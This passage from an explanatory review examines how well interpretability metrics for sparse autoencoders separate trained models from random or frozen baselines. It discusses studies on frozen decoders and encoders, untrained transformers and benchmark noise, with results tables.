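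- In the frozen encoder, every latent reads along a fixed random direction, and training shapes only its threshold and what it writes.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each writing direction can move during training, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They trained these on 500 million tokens, using the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama-3-8B (layer 16). Besides reconstruction, they measured three scores. The explanation score is how accurately a language model can pick out the text sequences that activate a latent, given a description of that latent. The probing score is how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession or the sentiment of a review, from a single latent. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact without changing others, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan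 while keeping its language as French.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The mean explanation score was 0.90 for fully trained latents and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing would score 0.5.

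Earlier explanation studies did not compare latents with random directions that are active as rarely. The frozen encoder comes close to providing this control. Each of its latents is a random projection with a learned threshold, active on average on about 0.2% of tokens. A minority of these directions are fairly easy to explain, but most score well below a typical trained latent. Sparsity can therefore account for some high explanation scores but not for the average of 0.90.

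### The headline and the appendix

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", with baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline came this close on all three scores. The frozen decoder was far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder was 0.06 behind on probing.

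An appendix reports significance tests of the differences, with three seeds for each SAE. The tests compare fully trained SAEs with five restricted versions (two of which use a different distribution of random directions) across two types of SAE and three layers, giving 30 comparisons per score. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

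The exceptions were more common in comparisons with a soft-frozen decoder. In editing, none of these six comparisons was significant, while 20 of the other 24 were. In probing, the trained SAEs were significantly better in two of the six soft-frozen comparisons and 19 of the other 24. Training therefore usually made a measurable difference when half of the SAE was truly random.

With only three seeds, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. At layer 19 of Gemma, a trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 on probing and a soft-frozen one scored 0.758, but the scores varied so much between seeds that the gap was not significant. The 30 comparisons are also not independent, because each group of five uses the same trained SAEs.

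Small gaps between SAEs can mean that a score has little room to vary. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on probing, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. If a failed SAE marks the bottom of the scale and the fully trained one marks the top, the editing scores at this layer have a range of only about 0.04. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.521, most of the way up that range, and the frozen encoder scored 0.498, less than a third of the way up.

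Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs themselves, and the appendix supports that reading. The scores do respond to training, but a good score is weak evidence of how much the SAE learned unless it is compared with a baseline.

### Choosing the random directions

The baselines also depended on whether the researchers drew isotropic or covariance-matched directions.

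| Model, layer and frozen part | Isotropic | Covariance-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12, decoder | 0.430 | 0.570 |
| Gemma, layer 12, encoder | 0.475 | 0.112 |
| Gemma, layer 19, decoder | 0.404 | 0.555 |
| Gemma, layer 19, encoder | 0.562 | 0.523 |
| Llama, layer 16, decoder | 0.268 | 0.426 |
| Llama, layer 16, encoder | 0.424 | 0.408 |

The values in the table are explained variances for BatchTopK SAEs. Covariance matching improved every frozen decoder in the table and made every frozen encoder worse, one of them drastically.

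Anisotropy probably explains both effects. A decoder has to reconstruct the activations, so directions along which they vary a lot help it. An encoder has to tell inputs apart, which is harder when covariance matching makes many of its latents near copies of one another. This harm would be greatest where a few components dominate most strongly, which may be why it was greater at layer 12 than at the other two layers.

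For their main comparisons, Korznikov and colleagues chose the better distribution for each baseline. This is sensible for a sanity check, since a weak baseline is too easy to beat. If they had used covariance-matched directions everywhere, they would have reported an explained variance of 0.11 for the frozen encoder and might have concluded that learning the encoder was essential.

Even the isotropic decoder's 0.43 does not require meaningful directions. The closest of its 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given vector, so by the formula for repeated choices, 160 choices leave just over a quarter of the vector's squared length unexplained. A good search could therefore explain around 70% of the variance using only random directions. A trained encoder does worse because it has to choose all 160 latents in a single step.

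### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The claim of near equality relies heavily on the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions are effectively random. They reason that a latent can represent a feature closely only if its starting direction already has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that feature. They calculate that the probability of this happening for any of the 73,728 latents is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed without learning meaningful directions.

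The calculation is correct, but a latent doesn't need to start within 0.8 of a feature to learn something about it. Let r be its starting direction and f a feature at right angles to r, both of length 1. The direction

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

also has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so the rule allows it, and its cosine with f is 0.6. A typical random direction in this space has a cosine of about 0.02 with f, so the latent can align with the feature about 30 times as closely as chance would.

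Several latents together can approximate a feature f more closely than one can. If ten equally active latents move towards f from starting directions at right angles to one another and to f, their outputs add up to a vector with 6 units along f and 0.8 units along each starting direction. The cosine of the sum with f is 6/√(36 + 6.4), or 0.92. With more than 70,000 latents, a soft-frozen SAE can approximate learned directions quite accurately even though no single latent can.

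Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table places these results between those for the frozen decoder and the fully trained one, and adds the highest cosine a latent can reach with a feature at right angles to its starting direction. All the decoders start from isotropic directions.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with the feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
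|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

They take the small change in probing and editing scores between limits of 0.80 and 0.95 as evidence that these scores are insensitive to learned directions. For editing, however, a small movement in a useful direction is apparently enough to improve the score. Compared with the frozen decoder, allowing the directions to move by just 18 degrees, to a cosine of 0.95, raised the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681 and closed more than 60% of the gap in explained variance. Probing shows no such pattern, so their interpretation fits that score better.

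The soft-frozen decoder tests how far decoder directions need to move. The researchers introduced it after noticing that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. They call this lazy training. The observation is useful, but it means the soft-frozen version is a lightly restricted SAE rather than a random baseline.

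Both kinds of frozen decoder have another problem as controls for explanation and probing scores. These scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both versions still train the encoder freely. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for these scores, and it had the lowest probing score of the three.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

One can also leave the SAE alone and randomise the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

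| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the mean and variance of the trained one |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but the trained embedding and output matrices stay |
| Step 0 | The model's original weights before any training |
| Noise control | The weights stay trained, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random embedding |

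In the noise control, the word "small" has a different vector each time it appears, so the activations contain no consistent information about the text. In both re-randomised versions and at step 0, each token has the same embedding every time, even where that embedding is random.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then judged whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the latent. In many settings, the latents of the random transformers scored about as well as those of the trained one. The noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results, and so did varying the dictionary size and sparsity in Pythia-160M.

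Reconstruction measures also did not clearly separate the versions. The re-randomised models resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 model did, possibly because re-randomising preserves the scale of each trained matrix. Here too, the choice of random baseline affects how special the trained network looks.

The latents in the random and trained models responded to different things. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, the published examples include latents for "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks", each active on a single token. One latent in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development.

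Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. If a share pᵢ of a latent's total activity falls on token i, its entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is zero for a latent that responds to one token, and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high explanation scores. But entropy alone would be a poor measure of abstraction, because it was highest in the noise control, where latents respond to many tokens for no reason.

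Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why a random network would have explainable latents. The first is that random layers preserve structure already in the text. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the features' directions but leaves z itself just as sparse, so an SAE can still be trained to find the features. A random rotation is the simplest case of such a matrix.

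The other explanation is that random layers add sparse structure of their own. To test this, the researchers passed structured synthetic data through a small random network with a ReLU, and did the same with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. At the same accuracy, SAEs could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise before the network, but the difference was small afterwards. Random layers therefore seem to produce outputs that SAEs can represent sparsely whatever the input. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

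The noise control suggests that the latents of random transformers are explainable because of token identity. A latent for "papers" really does respond to that word, so its explainability score is valid, but the score is not evidence that the network has learned to compute something.

### Replies from researchers

Some SAE researchers thought the result exposed a weakness in the scoring method more than in SAEs. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter offered to bet that latents from random networks were much worse. Another argued that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, because "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. This second commenter had found a latent that tracks position in the text, and did not expect a random transformer to have one.

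The discussion also cites an earlier version of the control, from 2023, in which researchers at Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features. They also found some features that responded to arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but could not interpret them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the token distribution alone does.

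Heap and colleagues accept much of this. They found the same contrast in their own examples and do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They object to relying on averages. If most latents in both networks respond to single tokens, the mean scores will be similar even if only the trained network also has abstract latents. The entropy results support both sides.

### Scores that fall when the SAE is random

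Other studies used an SAE with no learned directions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, replaced the weights of a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with random ones and set a single threshold that kept the number of active latents the same. A second version kept the trained weights but shuffled the decoder, so each latent wrote another latent's direction.

| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
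|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 3 datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger collection | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a misleading cue (SCR) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Disrupting one class only (TPP) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

SCR measures whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should predict profession. TPP measures whether deleting latents harms detection of one class but not the others.

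All six scores fell with random weights, so they can be used to detect the absence of learning, though the evidence for TPP is weak because its fall of 0.044 is only about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. On probing, the random SAE scored 0.744, which is about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Someone who saw only that score might take it for a modest success.

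Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or explanation scores, which confirms that these scores do not depend on the latents' decoder directions. It reduced editing performance as much as random weights did. Researchers who want to show that an SAE's directions are meaningful therefore need a score that uses the decoder.

In vision models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared latents with labels that people had given to photographs, much as Bau, Zhou and colleagues did for units. They matched each label to up to three latents and scored how well the latents' joint activity predicted it. They also edited images to change one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one on a bird, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. The score for this test,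 called TAPAScore, is

Δ(added attribute) − Δ(removed attribute),

where Δ is the average change in whether at least one matched latent is active. If the latents for the added attribute switch on in 40% of image pairs and those for the removed attribute switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Both scores fell clearly for an untrained SAE, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures did worse. One measure of whether latents respond to similar images hardly changed on either image collection, and another failed on one of the two. The third, CKNNA, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original representation remain neighbours in the SAE's, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. We should expect this from a measure based on closeness, since random projections roughly preserve distances and learning sparse latents may distort them.

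Untrained SAEs also matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew, because more latents give more chances for a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score at each dictionary size, and the difference is the SAE counterpart of the native-random gap. But their untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than a frozen one, and they did not test whether TAPAScore distinguishes trained SAEs from versions with only half their weights frozen.

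Dictionary size affects comparisons with units too. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses language models to predict clinical trial outcomes. It compared SAE latents with an untrained random dictionary of the same size and with 4,096 "dense neurons", the native coordinates of the same layer after a ReLU.

| Measure | SAE latents | Random dictionary | Native coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled attributes detected | 58 | 19 | 5 |
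| Share passing the standard test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Share passing the harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |

The SAE did best on every measure. The random dictionary detected more attributes than the native coordinates did, but a smaller share of its directions passed the two tests. Having more candidate directions can raise the number of attributes detected without raising the share of directions that pass. The accuracy of the trial predictions hardly distinguishes the dictionaries, since *SAE-Audit* reports only that the SAE's predictions were at least as accurate as the random dictionary's.

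### Noise and false confidence in the benchmarks

Interpreting a gap between a trained SAE and its baseline requires knowing how much the score varies between runs on the same SAE. Chanin scored one SAE five times with different seeds and calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level. That difference was 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.016 for explanation and 0.004 for editing.

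The headline probing gap in Korznikov and colleagues' paper, 0.69 against 0.72, is therefore about as large as the noise between two single runs. The threshold for explanation scores assumes a sample of 1,000 latents. They used 200, which would make the threshold roughly √5 times as large, or about 0.035, so the gap of 0.87 against 0.90 is also within the noise. These measurements are too imprecise to show whether a trained SAE is better.

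A score can also pass the random-weights test and still be a poor guide to quality. SCR fell to zero for both damaged SAEs, as a good score should. But when Chanin trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real activations, SCR and TPP scores with 500 deleted latents fell as training progressed. Most published comparisons involve ranking trained SAEs, which is much harder than telling a trained SAE from a random one.

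Probing did better on the synthetic data. Its scores generally rose as the SAE's directions matched the true features more closely, with rank correlations of up to 0.87, although many SAEs reached almost perfect accuracy long before they had recovered the features perfectly. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable score in the audit, but it still separated variants of the same type of SAE poorly.
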